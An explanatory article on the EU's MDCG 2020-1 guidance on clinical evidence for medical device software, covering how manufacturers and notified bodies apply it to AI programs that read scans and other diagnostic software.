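# MDCG 2020-1: the EU guidance on clinical evidence for medical device software, and its use for AI

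## What is MDCG 2020-1, and which law does it explain?

MDCG 2020-1 is a 21-page document on the clinical evidence that medical software needs in the European Union. Its full title is *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software*. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which consists of representatives of all member states and a chair from the European Commission, endorsed it in March 2020. The guidance is for manufacturers of products as different as a phone app that reads a stool test and a program that finds organs in CT scans. Many such products now use machine learning, and manufacturers certify them with the same guidance, although the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" do not appear in it.

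MDCG 2020-1 explains two EU laws. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), or Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), covers medical devices in general. Regulation (EU) 2017/746 (IVDR) covers in vitro diagnostics, which test samples from the body, such as blood or stool. Software can come under either law, depending on what its manufacturer intends it to do. Legislators have amended both laws since 2017, and the current consolidated text of the MDR dates from 19 July 2026.

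### Risk classes and the CE mark

With few exceptions, a medical device needs a CE mark before anyone may sell it in the EU. By affixing the mark, the manufacturer declares that the device meets the requirements of the regulation. Before doing so, the manufacturer must complete a procedure called conformity assessment. For most devices in the lowest risk class, the manufacturer carries it out alone. For devices in higher classes, a notified body has to check the manufacturer's work. Notified bodies are independent organisations, many of them private companies, that national authorities designate for this task. They charge manufacturers for this work.

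The MDR has four risk classes. In its December 2025 proposal to reform the MDR and IVDR, the European Commission describes class I as low risk, IIa as low to medium, IIb as medium to high and III as high. The IVDR has a separate scale from A to D, which also accounts for risk to public health. A class C test, for example, carries a high risk for the individual and a moderate one for the public.

The MDR has a separate rule for classifying software, Rule 11 in Annex VIII. According to the rule's opening text, as reproduced by the consultancy Johner Institute, software that provides information for diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is class IIa. It is class IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration of someone's health, and class III if the decision could lead to death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors physiological processes is also class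 IIa, or IIb if a change in vital signs could mean immediate danger. All other software is class I. A program that informs diagnosis or treatment will therefore almost always be in class IIa or higher, and its manufacturer will need a notified body to certify it.

### What the law asks for

MDCG 2020-1 interprets the duty in Article 61(1) of the MDR and Article 56(1) of the IVDR: "The manufacturer shall specify and justify the level of clinical evidence necessary" to show that the device meets the relevant safety and performance requirements. That level must suit the device's characteristics and its intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer claims for it. This wording doesn't specify a number of patients, a study design or a minimum accuracy. The manufacturer proposes a level of evidence and argues for it, and the notified body accepts the argument or sends it back. Most practical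 questions are therefore about what makes a good argument, and the law leaves plenty of room for guidance on them.

"Clinical evidence" means much the same in both laws. It is the clinical data on a device and the results of evaluating them, in sufficient amount and quality for a qualified person to judge whether the device is safe and achieves its intended clinical benefit. This evaluation is called clinical evaluation in the MDR and performance evaluation in the IVDR. The two laws differ more in the terms this definition depends on.

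| Term | MDR | IVDR |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical data | Safety or performance information from the use of a device: clinical investigations of it, published studies of an equivalent device, peer-reviewed reports of clinical experience with either, and post-market surveillance | In particular, peer-reviewed literature, consensus positions of professional associations, other data on similar devices, and post-market surveillance |
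| Clinical benefit | A positive impact on a person's health, in measurable outcomes that matter to patients (outcomes related to diagnosis included), or on patient management or public health | A positive impact related to the device's function, such as screening, monitoring or diagnosis, or on patient management or public health |
| Clinical performance | The ability to achieve the intended purpose and thereby bring patients a clinical benefit | The ability to yield results that correlate with a clinical condition or a physiological state |

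The MDR has a legal definition of clinical data, which ties the data to use of the device or an equivalent one. For the IVDR, the MDCG compiled a definition from two of the regulation's annexes. This definition is looser and can cover a professional society's consensus statement. The MDR describes clinical benefit in terms of the patient's health, while the IVDR describes it in terms of what the test does.

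### Accurate information as a benefit

That last difference matters a great deal for software. A hip implant acts on the patient, so its manufacturer can look for the benefit in less pain or better movement. A program that flags a possible tumour on a scan helps the patient only if a radiologist accepts the flag, someone takes a biopsy, and a treatment exists and works. The MDCG therefore accepts that the benefit of medical software "may lie in providing accurate medical information on patients", while the patient's final outcome depends on what further tests and treatments are available. Where appropriate, the manufacturer compares the software's information with what other diagnostic methods provide.

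The MDCG took this reasoning from recital 64 of the IVDR. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles and impose no duties of their own.) The recital describes the benefit of in vitro diagnostics as "fundamentally different" from that of drugs and therapeutic devices. The MDCG softened this to "may deviate" from that of drugs and other devices, and applied the idea to all medical device software, including software under the MDR. The MDR's definition of benefit gives this broader application some support, since it includes outcomes related to diagnosis and effects on patient management. The MDCG's reading is reasonable, though a court could in principle read the MDR more strictly.

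Whether accurate information counts as a sufficient benefit greatly affects a manufacturer's costs. A manufacturer can often show accuracy by testing its software against expert readings of stored scans, whereas showing that the software improves health might require following patients for years. For software with no claim to measurable patient outcomes, the MDCG even accepts predictable, reliable use and good usability as the way to achieve clinically relevant output. But it asks for separate evidence for each claimed benefit, so a company that advertises fewer deaths needs data on deaths.

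### Where the three components come from

The MDCG sorts clinical evidence into three components: valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance. It adapted them from N41, a 2017 document on clinical evaluation titled *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). The IMDRF is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world that writes common principles for its members to adopt. In N41, the IMDRF phrased the components as three questions for the manufacturer. Is there a valid link between the software's output and the clinical condition it targets? Does the software correctly process its input to produce accurate, reliable and precise output? Does using that output achieve the intended purpose in the target population during actual care?

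The scheme is older than N41 and comes from laboratory testing. An appendix to N41 compares its process with 2012 guidance on in vitro diagnostics from the Global Harmonization Task Force, the IMDRF's predecessor. In slides from September 2017, the IMDRF (2017) gave "scientific validity" and "clinical performance" as other names for the first and third components. EU legislators used the same vocabulary in the IVDR, whose definition of performance evaluation covers scientific validity, analytical performance and, where applicable, clinical performance. The MDR's definition of clinical evaluation has no such division, so the three components are set out in law for a stool-test app but only in guidance for a program that reads CT scans under the MDR.

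N41 is still a current IMDRF document, though its principles are voluntary. The IMDRF's implementation report of 1 September 2026 (IMDRF, 2026) lists eight jurisdictions as having implemented it in full, including the EU, China and the United States. It lists Canada, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom as having implemented it in part, and Argentina as not having implemented it. The forum's software group has a mandate to refine its older documents as needed, but its latest reported work is on predetermined change control plans, with which a manufacturer gets specified future changes to a device approved in advance. The group was finishing a text on these plans in March, according to the IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device Working Group Update* (2026).

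The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued N41 as its own guidance, *Software as a Medical Device (SAMD)* (2017), but withdrew it in January 2026. *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026), from the law firm Akin Gump, dates the withdrawal to 6 January, while *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), from the law firm Sheppard Mullin, gives 7 January. The trade journalist McCarty wrote in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* (2026) that the step seemed to fit the agency's recent relaxation of its rules for digital health. Eight months after the withdrawal, the IMDRF still listed the United States as a full implementer of N41. Members report their own status, and "implemented" means that a regulator follows the principles, so the entry may be defensible, or nobody may have updated it.

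The withdrawal probably changed little for American manufacturers. The FDA had stated in the preface that the document did not alter its expectations for submissions, and that the principles gave the agency "an initial framework" for developing its own approach. The MDCG used almost the same sentence about European regulators in 2020. Unlike the FDA, the Europeans went on to write software guidance around the three components, and that guidance does not depend on whether the FDA keeps its copy.

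### Which software the guidance covers

Before turning to evidence, a manufacturer needs to determine whether its program is a medical device and, if so, in which class. For both questions, the MDCG first directs developers to a companion document, MDCG 2019-11, on the qualification and classification of software. MDCG 2020-1 applies once the program counts as medical device software, meaning it is intended, alone or in combination, for a purpose in the legal definition of a medical device or an in vitro diagnostic.

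Because software often works through another device, MDCG 2020-1 includes a table of three cases that sets out how far the evaluation has to reach.

In the simplest case, the software has an independent medical purpose and a claimed benefit of its own. An example is a program that detects aneurysms on abdominal CT scans. The manufacturer evaluates this kind of software alone.

In the next case, the software has a medical purpose, but its claimed benefit comes from driving or influencing another device. The manufacturer has to evaluate the software and device together. If the software works with several devices, each foreseen and clinically viable combination needs its own evaluation, which can quickly add work. One of the MDCG's examples, a closed-loop ventilator, fits this case best. The software analyses the patient's exhaled carbon dioxide and blood oxygen, then adjusts the ventilator's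 frequency, volume and pressure to hold a target set by the clinician, so nobody needs to make periodic adjustments. The MDCG wants pre-clinical and clinical investigations of the entire loop. This makes sense because a wrong reading would affect the patient's breathing without a clinician checking it first, and testing the software on recorded data would not show how the patient responds.

The table's last row covers software that drives or influences a device and has no medical purpose or claimed benefit of its own. The evidence for this software belongs with the evidence for that device, and MDCG 2020-1 does not apply to the software separately. The example is a smartphone app that duplicates the controls of an insulin pump. The app creates no medical information, so the manufacturer evaluates it together with the pump. The MDCG still calls the app "medical device software", which is hard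 to reconcile with its own definition. If the app also calculated a dose from glucose readings, it would produce medical information, and by the MDCG's reasoning it would probably not belong in this row.

The MDR's classification rules make a similar distinction. Under rule 3.3 of Annex VIII (reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*), software that drives a device or influences its use falls in the same class as that device, while software independent of any other device is classified on its own.

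### Legal force and revisions

MDCG 2020-1 is not legally binding. Its cover page states that the MDCG has endorsed it, that it is not a European Commission document, and that no one may take it as the Commission's official position. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give binding interpretations of EU law. The European Commission's *Guidance* web page describes MDCG documents as a common understanding of how to apply the two regulations. *MDCG Guidance for Medical Devices*, from the Slovenian regulator JAZMP, calls their use recommended but not legally binding. A manufacturer may satisfy Article 61(1) in another way, but few are likely to try, because they would have to persuade a notified body without relying on a text that the member states' representatives have endorsed.

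The text of MDCG 2020-1 has not changed since March 2020. The MDCG noted in 2020 that the document was subject to revision once general guidance on clinical and performance evaluation, for all devices and not only software, had appeared. Such guidance came out for in vitro diagnostics in January 2022, as MDCG 2022-2, but no new version of MDCG 2020-1 followed. The European Commission's *MDCG Subgroups / Working Groups, and their guidance and other documents* (2024), a working-group list from December 2024, marks MDCG 2019-11 for revision but not MDCG 2020-1.

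The revision of MDCG 2019-11 appeared in June 2025. In the same month, the MDCG published questions and answers on how the two device regulations interact with the EU's AI Act. *MDCG updates guidance on device classification, EMDN, and supply disruptions* (Eglovitch and Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that the MDCG also revised its classification documents in April 2026. The MDCG has therefore recently updated its guidance on how to categorise software, but its guidance on how to prove that software works predates most of today's medical AI. *MDCG guidance, in plain English*, a list by the consultancy OpenRegulatory that includes documents from November 2026, still gives the March 2020 text of MDCG 2020-1 as the current one.

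## What evidence does the guidance ask for, step by step?

An evaluation starts with a plan that lists the evidence the software needs. The manufacturer then gathers the relevant data, notes any gaps, judges the data's quality, and analyses whether the data show that the device meets the safety and performance requirements. It writes this up in a report and updates the report for the life of the product. All medical devices go through these stages. For software, the MDCG wants every evaluation to cover valid clinical association, technical performance and clinical performance.

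### Valid clinical association

Valid clinical association is the extent to which the software's output relates to the condition or physiological state it targets. The MDCG gives the example of software that detects heart arrhythmia from sounds recorded by a digital stethoscope. The manufacturer has to show that abnormal heart sounds are associated with arrhythmia. How accurately the software detects those sounds is a separate matter, and accurate detection can't make up for a missing association.

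The link must be clinically accepted or well founded. The MDCG takes this to mean that the broad medical community accepts it "and/or" that peer-reviewed literature describes it. On a literal reading, one published paper would be enough, but a manufacturer with a single small study would struggle to argue that it has a sufficient amount of evidence.

The evidence often already exists, and accepted sources include technical standards, guidelines from medical societies, systematic literature reviews, earlier clinical investigations, and registries. If these leave a gap, the manufacturer can run a proof-of-concept study, analyse real-world data or carry out a new clinical investigation. Gaps are most likely where the idea behind the product is new. In N41, the IMDRF gives the example of software that combines mood or pollen count with gait and blood pressure to detect an early decline in health.

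The MDCG describes checking the association as "the first step", but also writes that the three components "do not represent a distinct stepwise approach" and calls them a methodological principle. In practice, a manufacturer will usually search the literature first, because this is cheap and because testing a program with no association to any condition would waste money. If the literature doesn't establish the association, data on clinical performance can help to do so, and one study may therefore provide evidence of both the association and clinical performance.

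Companies have less freedom over the order of these steps for some in vitro diagnostics. In an interventional clinical performance study, the test results may influence how doctors treat the participants. Under Article 58(5) of the IVDR, a company may normally start such a study only after it has demonstrated analytical performance and scientific validity. This order is a legal condition that protects participants, so guidance cannot relax it.

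### Technical performance

Technical performance is the software's ability to generate the intended output from its input accurately, reliably and precisely. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary software engineering, in which developers test single units of code, then how the units work together, then the whole system. They can also run the software on previously collected patient data or on a curated database, a structured collection that people have built and checked with great effort.

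The MDCG lists 16 characteristics that a manufacturer might demonstrate. Some could apply to any computer system, such as availability, confidentiality and the absence of unacceptable cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Others come from laboratory testing, such as linearity and the limit of detection, which is the smallest amount of a substance that a test can pick up. These laboratory characteristics suit a stool-test app but are a poor fit for a program that outlines organs. The list only gives examples, so the manufacturer of the organ-outlining program can leave them out.

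The list also includes generalisability, which the MDCG defines as the software's ability to extend the performance seen on a specified set of data to the broader intended population. A program developed on scans from one hospital may do worse on another hospital's scanners. A manufacturer that finds such a gap may need new evidence from "real-life datasets". The guidance doesn't specify how many sites or scanners are enough.

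### Clinical performance

Clinical performance is the software's ability to produce clinically relevant output in line with its intended purpose. The manufacturer should show that it has tested the software for the intended uses and target populations, in the conditions and environments where people will use it, and with every intended user group. An app for both cardiologists and patients therefore needs testing with both. Only features for which the manufacturer claims a clinical benefit need evidence of clinical performance.

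The MDCG took its eleven example measures from N41. Seven of them describe how well a program distinguishes patients who have a condition from those who do not. To see how these seven measures differ, suppose a program checks 10,000 scans for a disease with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The disease affects 2% of patients in one population and 20% in another.

| Measure | Meaning | At 2% prevalence | At 20% prevalence |
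|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of ill patients the program flags | 90% | 90% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients it correctly leaves unflagged | 95% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who are ill | 27% | 82% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged patients who are healthy | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | How many times likelier a flag is in an ill patient than in a healthy one | 18 | 18 |
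| Negative likelihood ratio | The same comparison for the absence of a flag | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Odds ratio | Odds of a flag in ill patients, divided by the odds in healthy ones | 171 | 171 |

At 2% prevalence, 200 of the 10,000 patients are ill, and the program flags 180 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 healthy patients, which makes 490 false alarms. Only 180 of 670 flags are right, or about 27%. At 20% prevalence there are 1,800 correct flags and 400 false alarms, so about 82% are right. As a formula, with prevalence *p*:

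positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

The program has the same sensitivity and specificity in both cases, but in the first population nearly three in four of its flags are wrong, and each might lead to another scan or a biopsy. A company that tests its software on patients already referred to a specialist, then sells it for screening the general public, could report a much higher predictive value than screening clinics would see. Real results could be even worse than in this example, which holds sensitivity fixed, because screening tends to find earlier and milder disease, which a program may miss more often. The target population matters so much in the guidance because an accuracy figure means little without knowing which patients it came from.

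Of the remaining measures, usability concerns whether people can operate the software effectively and learn it easily, and a confidence interval gives the statistical uncertainty of a result. The number needed to treat is the average number of patients doctors must diagnose or treat for one person to be affected, and the number needed to harm is its counterpart for adverse effects. A test on stored scans can't normally provide either number, because both depend on what happens to patients afterwards.

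### How much evidence is enough?

Neither the law nor the guidance sets a minimum for clinical evidence. The MDCG gives questions for judging whether the data are sufficient in amount and quality, and says its lists are not exhaustive.

To judge whether it has enough data, the manufacturer should ask whether the data support the intended use, including the target groups, clinical claims and contraindications. It should also ask whether anyone has investigated the clinical risks and performance, and whether the tests took account of the software's inputs, outputs, algorithms and connections to other systems. Finally, it should consider how innovative the product is and how long it has been on the market. Presumably a more innovative product needs more data, though the MDCG doesn't say so explicitly.

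To assess quality, the manufacturer should ask whether the study design suited its objective, whether the data set was appropriate and "actual" (probably meaning up to date), and whether the statistics could support a valid conclusion. The manufacturer should also check for conflicts of interest and for compliance with ethical and legal requirements.

These questions are sensible but leave a lot open. Suppose the hypothetical program were tested on 1,000 scans from the population with 2% prevalence. Only about 20 of the patients would be ill. If the program flagged 18 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 70% to 97%. With 10,000 scans and 180 of 200 ill patients flagged, the interval would narrow to about 85% to 93%. The guidance does not establish whether the smaller study is enough.

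Manufacturers must also weigh benefit against risk in light of the state of the art. The MDCG defines the state of the art as what is generally accepted as good practice in medicine and technology, which is not necessarily the most advanced solution. The benchmark for a program that reads scans is therefore ordinary radiology practice, even if a laboratory has a better algorithm.

When the evidence falls short, a company can collect more. The IMDRF suggests that it could instead change the software or narrow the intended use to what the available evidence supports. Narrowing the use is often the cheapest option. The company in the screening example could limit its claim to referred patients.

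### Stored data or a new study?

In a retrospective study, researchers run the software on stored records. In a prospective study, they recruit patients and collect data from then on, which takes longer and costs more.

According to the MDCG, a prospective study "may be required" for software that determines a patient's future state, such as a prognosis or a predisposition to disease, and for software whose output affects clinical outcomes or decisions about patient management. For other software, retrospective analysis may be more appropriate if the manufacturer has access to enough good data from the target population.

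The scope of the second situation is unclear. Nearly all diagnostic software is meant to influence what doctors do next, so on a broad reading almost every manufacturer might need a prospective study. The MDCG can hardly have meant this, because its own examples allow retrospective data for diagnostic programs. It justifies retrospective analysis on the grounds that "there is no impact on patient management" and that the research adds no risk for patients. Both points hold for any study on stored records, whatever the product does later. The word "may" leaves the manufacturer and its notified body to decide whether a prospective study is needed.

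A manufacturer that runs a retrospective study on stored data before market launch still has to meet the MDR's formal requirements for clinical investigations "as far as appropriate".

The law is stricter for class III and implantable devices. Article 61(4) of the MDR (*Clinical Evaluation and Clinical Investigations*, 2017) requires their manufacturers to perform clinical investigations, with a few exceptions. A company can avoid a new investigation if it has modified its own marketed device, shown that the two versions are equivalent, obtained the notified body's endorsement of that equivalence, and has sufficient clinical evidence for the original. Relying on a competitor's device also requires a contract giving full, continuing access to its technical documentation, which few competitors would want to sign.

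Other exceptions cover devices with sufficient clinical data that were lawfully marketed under the older EU directives, and a list of simple products such as sutures, staples and screws. The Commission adopted a longer list on 20 March 2026, according to *EU MDR*, a notice from the Portuguese innovation institute IPN. The additions are well-established technologies with stable designs and a long history of use, so the longer list is unlikely to help makers of new software.

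Under the IVDR, devices in every risk class need a clinical performance study unless the manufacturer duly justifies relying on other sources of clinical performance data (Article 56(4)). This default applies even to a low-risk diagnostic app, whereas the MDR has no such default for a class IIb program.

### When non-clinical testing is enough

Article 61(10) of the MDR lets a manufacturer show conformity without clinical data where such data are "not deemed appropriate". The manufacturer must then explain why non-clinical methods alone are adequate. These methods include bench testing, performance evaluation and pre-clinical evaluation, and the MDCG adds usability assessment. Class III and implantable devices remain subject to the rule on clinical investigations.

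The justification must rest on the results of risk management and consider how the device interacts with the body, its intended clinical performance, and the manufacturer's claims. The MDCG also wants the manufacturer to assess alternative diagnostic and treatment options. Software usually has little direct interaction with the body, which may make the justification easier, but an ambitious claim makes it harder.

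A manufacturer that uses Article 61(10) must still carry out a clinical evaluation and present its justification in the clinical evaluation report. Team-NB (2026), an association of notified bodies, considers that the route may remain available even when some clinical data exist. The MDCG describes a similar option for in vitro diagnostics, with the justification in the performance evaluation plan and report.

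### Two programs and a stool test

The second annex applies the method to specific examples. The MDCG warns that these are general indications and don't confirm a route for any real device.

One is an app that analyses sleep with a phone's or wearable's accelerometer and microphone. Its manufacturer makes three claims. The app determines sleep quality that affects general well-being, monitors sleep in patients with disorders such as sleep apnoea, and estimates how likely CPAP treatment is to succeed. (CPAP, or continuous positive airway pressure, keeps a sleeper's airway open with a steady flow of air.)

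The manufacturer starts with the literature. Researchers have established that duration, efficiency and fragmentation are objective measures of sleep quality, and that sleep quality affects concentration, mood and risk factors for cardiovascular disease. The manufacturer must also address whether movement and sound data correspond to these measures. But researchers have not established well that sleep quality predicts the success of CPAP, so the manufacturer needs new clinical data for the third claim.

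For technical performance, the manufacturer tests whether the app calculates its sleep score reliably and reproducibly, and whether it works with the devices that contain the sensors. For clinical performance, the manufacturer assesses usability and runs a retrospective study to confirm that sleep quality predicts CPAP success. This study would also fill the gap in the evidence for the clinical association.

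The choice of a retrospective study is surprising because the app predicts a patient's future state, and the MDCG says a prospective study may be needed in such cases. The choice is defensible if suitable records exist, which would need to include sensor recordings from before treatment and reliable information on how each patient then fared. If only patients who stayed on CPAP had complete records, the app could look better than it is. A manufacturer without good records would have to recruit patients or drop the claim.

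The other program, for CT scans, needs less new evidence. It detects organs and structures automatically "with the accuracy of a radiologist", and its manufacturer claims it finds abdominal aortic aneurysms, compression fractures of the vertebrae and liver cysts. The literature establishes the normal shape and size of the anatomy, and shows that segmentation (outlining structures on an image) correlates well with the structures' actual shape and size. The MDCG finds no gap in the evidence for the association.

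The manufacturer then verifies basic functions, including image display, contrast adjustment and measurement, and confirms the software's accuracy, sensitivity and reliability. The MDCG considers a usability assessment with the intended users sufficient for clinical performance when combined with the association and the technical results. A retrospective analysis "can be performed" where data are available. If the available data don't represent the variability of the inputs, the manufacturer could conduct a prospective investigation to cover what is missing.

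This is not much evidence for a program that looks for aneurysms. A usability assessment can't show that software matches a radiologist, so the technical tests have to show it, presumably by comparing the software's results with expert readings. The literature in the example also concerns normal anatomy and outlining, and detecting a fracture or a cyst requires more than that. The MDCG doesn't give the program's risk class. A missed aneurysm can rupture and kill, and if a notified body put the software in class III for that reason, the manufacturer would normally need a clinical investigation. Companies with similar products should be careful about relying on this example.

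The annex's in vitro example is an app that photographs a stool test and reads its colour to estimate levels of calprotectin, a protein linked to bowel inflammation. The manufacturer reviews literature on how calprotectin relates to the disease and its stages, compares the app's colour reading with human observation, and measures sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. The manufacturer also claims that the app saves patients unnecessary clinic visits, which accuracy figures alone wouldn't support. The international regulators' forum IMDRF (2026) organised its February draft on clinical evidence for in vitro diagnostics around the same components, with a separate section on software.

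### New releases and monitoring

Software changes more often than most devices. At each new release, the manufacturer should consider validating clinical performance again. If it decides not to, it must justify that decision in the technical documentation. Skipping the validation would be easy to justify for a corrected spelling mistake in a menu, but not for a new detection algorithm.

The manufacturer can also validate a single module if it functions independently of the others. For example, if the CT program had separate modules for aneurysms, fractures and cysts, and the company changed only the cyst module, it could limit the new validation to that module. But if all three relied on the same segmentation step, a change to that step could affect every result. When a combination of modules changes the product's indications and intended purpose, the MDCG asks for an evaluation of the final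 configuration.

Once the software is in use, the manufacturer should monitor its safety and performance actively and continuously. Sources include complaints, user feedback, new research and post-market clinical follow-up (the planned collection of clinical data after launch). Because software is often connected, the manufacturer can also collect real-world performance data directly and use them to spot malfunctions or systematic misuse. Both regulations require manufacturers to keep the evaluation up to date. This includes updating, at least once a year, the clinical follow-up report for class III and implantable devices under the MDR and the performance evaluation report for class C and D devices under the IVDR.

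Monitoring can also lead to new products. The MDCG accepts that a company may launch software with a first set of validated benefits and use real-world data to form hypotheses about further functions and uses.

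## How is the guidance used to certify AI devices, and what evidence results?

A manufacturer sets out its evidence in a clinical evaluation report and submits it to the notified body with the rest of the device's technical documentation. The notified body's assessors review it, ask questions and make a recommendation, and a separate decision maker then grants or refuses the certificate. MDCG 2020-1 mostly affects the manufacturer's side of this process, and the standard form for the assessors' conclusions doesn't mention it.

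### What the manufacturer submits

COCIR's *White Paper on MDR Article 61(10)* (2022) illustrates what a report on an AI device might contain. COCIR, a European trade association for makers of medical imaging equipment and health software, applied MDCG 2020-1 in several case studies. One covers a hypothetical program that divides the brain into regions on MR scans and marks areas that look like cancer. A physician has to confirm or reject the output.

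The company first tests technical performance on a digital phantom, a computer model of human anatomy built from real scans. It inserts artificial lesions of various sizes and shapes and measures how well the program detects them. The company knows exactly where every lesion in the phantom is, which it can't know for a living brain.

For clinical performance, the company runs a retrospective study in which radiologists read stored scans with and without the program. Laboratory analysis of tissue has already confirmed the patients' tumours, and independent neuroradiologists have labelled each tumour's location, volume and stage. The program passes if radiologists detect cancer more accurately with its help. This is much stronger evidence than the usability assessment that the MDCG accepted for its CT example, because it measures how much the program helps radiologists. But COCIR mentions only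 scans from patients with confirmed tumours. A real study would also need scans without tumours to show how often the program raises false alarms in healthy people.

These tests go in different parts of the technical documentation. *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026), from Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, has separate sections for software validation and clinical evaluation, and several people at the notified body may review one submission. Team-NB warns that test reports alone aren't enough, and that manufacturers should link each test to the risk it addresses. It also reports that assessments often stall because a manufacturer has described the intended purpose inconsistently. For AI this can be a serious flaw, since "detects tumours" and "helps radiologists detect tumours" require different studies.

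A recent EU implementing regulation limits how long the notified body may take. According to RAPS's *European Commission publishes implementing regulation on conformity assessments by notified bodies*, the notified body has 90 days to assess a device's technical documentation and, after its final review, 20 days to reach a decision and issue the certificate. (RAPS is a professional society for regulatory specialists.)

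### What the assessor records

Under the MDR, assessors record their review of the clinical evidence in a standard form, the MDCG's *Clinical evaluation assessment report template* (2020), or MDCG 2020-13. The table applies the template's main parts to the brain program.

| Part of the form | What the assessor records | Example for the brain program |
|---|---|---|
| Device and evaluation plan | Intended purpose, patients, novel features, claimed benefits and the outcomes that would show them | Whether the program is for all brain scans or only for patients with suspected cancer |
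| State of the art | Benchmarks for safety and performance, and whether any surrogate endpoints are justified | How well radiologists do without the program, and whether better detection can stand in for better health |
| Literature | Search terms, databases, and whether the manufacturer included unfavourable results | Studies linking features of MR scans to tumours |
| Clinical investigations | Design, patient numbers and endpoints, or why having no investigation is acceptable | The reader study, or the argument for relying on it |
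| Monitoring after launch | Whether the follow-up plan is adequate | A planned study in hospitals |
| Instructions and labelling | Whether the evidence supports the stated purpose, patients and users | Whether the instructions warn about scans unlike those in the study |

The assessor then summarises benefits and risks, lists open questions, and makes a recommendation to the decision maker. The recommendation also covers how long the certificate should last, any conditions on it, and milestones for reviewing new evidence.

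The MDCG published this form four months after MDCG 2020-1, but the form doesn't cite that guidance. It mentions software only as a possible part of a device. It has a field for clinical performance, as the MDR defines it, but none for valid clinical association or technical performance. An assessor can still cover both, with evidence of the association under the literature review and software tests mainly in the broader technical documentation assessment report, which the form cross-references. The form sets only the minimum content, so the notified body's own procedures determine whether the assessor checks the three components one by one.

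The MDCG issued separate guidance on the broader report in November 2026. RAPS's *MDCG guidance addresses NB assessments of technical documentation under MDR* says it covers what these reports must contain. OpenRegulatory lists it as MDCG 2026-7 and notes that it includes a template for notified bodies' evaluations of manufacturers' periodic safety reports.

The clinical form also has no box for failure. For each topic, the assessor can tick "compliant" or "compliant except for a minor problem", and the MDCG wants the boxes ticked only after the manufacturer has resolved all other problems. The finished report doesn't need to list all the deficiencies found along the way, so two programs could have nearly identical reports even if one passed at once and the other passed only after its manufacturer ran a new study.

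For many class IIa and IIb devices, notified bodies assess the documentation of only a sample from the manufacturer's range, so they don't necessarily review every product this closely. A start-up whose only product is one AI program gains nothing from sampling, because that program's documentation will be assessed.

### Questions specific to AI

The MDCG's form has no questions about AI, but notified bodies have published some. In November 2024, Team-NB and IG-NB, an alliance of German notified bodies, adopted *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), a 28-page questionnaire. They prepared it in response to requests in MDCG 2022-14, the MDCG's 2022 plan to increase notified bodies' capacity and avoid device shortages. Team-NB (2024) says manufacturers should read the questionnaire together with the two device regulations and the MDCG's guidance on medical device software, so it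 supplements MDCG 2020-1.

The questionnaire doesn't cover the specific requirements of the EU's AI Act. Team-NB promised a comprehensive revision to cover them, but noted that the Act overlaps considerably with existing rules and standards for software. Team-NB's (2026) list of position papers, dated 30 June 2026, still gave version 1.1, from December 2024, as the active version. Individual notified bodies also publish general instructions for submitting technical documentation, such as BSI's *MDR Documentation Submission* (2026).

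None of these documents is law. Team-NB calls MDCG documents "suggested guidance" in its submission guide, and each notified body reserves the right to ask for more. A manufacturer that follows MDCG 2020-1 closely can still get further questions.

### When are non-clinical data enough?

Many of those questions concern Article 61(10), the MDR's exception for devices for which clinical data are not appropriate. COCIR wants manufacturers of low- and medium-risk imaging products to be able to use it widely. It argues that an imaging program affects patients only indirectly, through a doctor's decisions, and that controlled tests can be more informative than messy clinical data. The right answer for a phantom is known, and researchers can run the same test on a competing product. The manufacturer would then check its conclusions in hospitals after launch.

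COCIR's members would save time and money under this approach, but the argument has some merit. A basic image viewer, another of COCIR's examples, has to let radiologists see the images properly. Image quality tests can show whether it does, and a trial of patients' survival would be a poor way to find out.

The argument is weaker for programs that interpret images. COCIR claims that the brain program "ultimately" leads to better patient outcomes and lower healthcare costs, but the program's pre-launch tests measure neither. Under MDCG 2020-1, each claimed benefit needs its own evidence, so the company would have to support those claims or drop them. For another program, which measures organs and lesions on CT scans, COCIR plans a randomised study in stroke patients, but only after launch. The study would compare recurrence, disability and deaths with and without the program. Until the results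 are available, doctors would be using the program without knowing whether it helps their patients.

COCIR justifies this order by saying that a prospective imaging study can't establish the right answer, which comes from biopsies, surgery or later follow-up. But that is a reason for a longer study, since researchers can recruit patients, record the program's output and wait for those results. The better argument is that a long trial before launch could keep a useful program out of hospitals for years, and the company might have replaced the tested version by the time the trial ends.

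The notified bodies took a narrower view in Team-NB's *Clinical Evaluation Based on Non-Clinical Data* (2026). They want the manufacturer to list every safety and performance measure that matters for the intended purpose, then determine from the state of the art how experts normally verify each one. The exception applies only if validated non-clinical methods are enough for all the critical measures. It is less likely to apply if the device's output triggers immediate treatment, if results vary with patients' characteristics, or if the device is central to a diagnosis, all of which could be true of AI that reads scans.

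Team-NB's list of common deficiencies includes several arguments that software companies might be tempted to make. A manufacturer can't invoke the exception on the grounds that it lacks clinical data, that data would be difficult to collect, or that the only benefit is to patient management. Team-NB also objects to usability data in place of clinically relevant endpoints, so a company that copied the MDCG's CT example and relied on Article 61(10) could run into trouble. On AI specifically, Team-NB says only that a device can interact with the human body without touching it, as when AI interacts with "cognitive processes". It doesn't explain this, but one example would be a radiologist who starts to trust the program too much.

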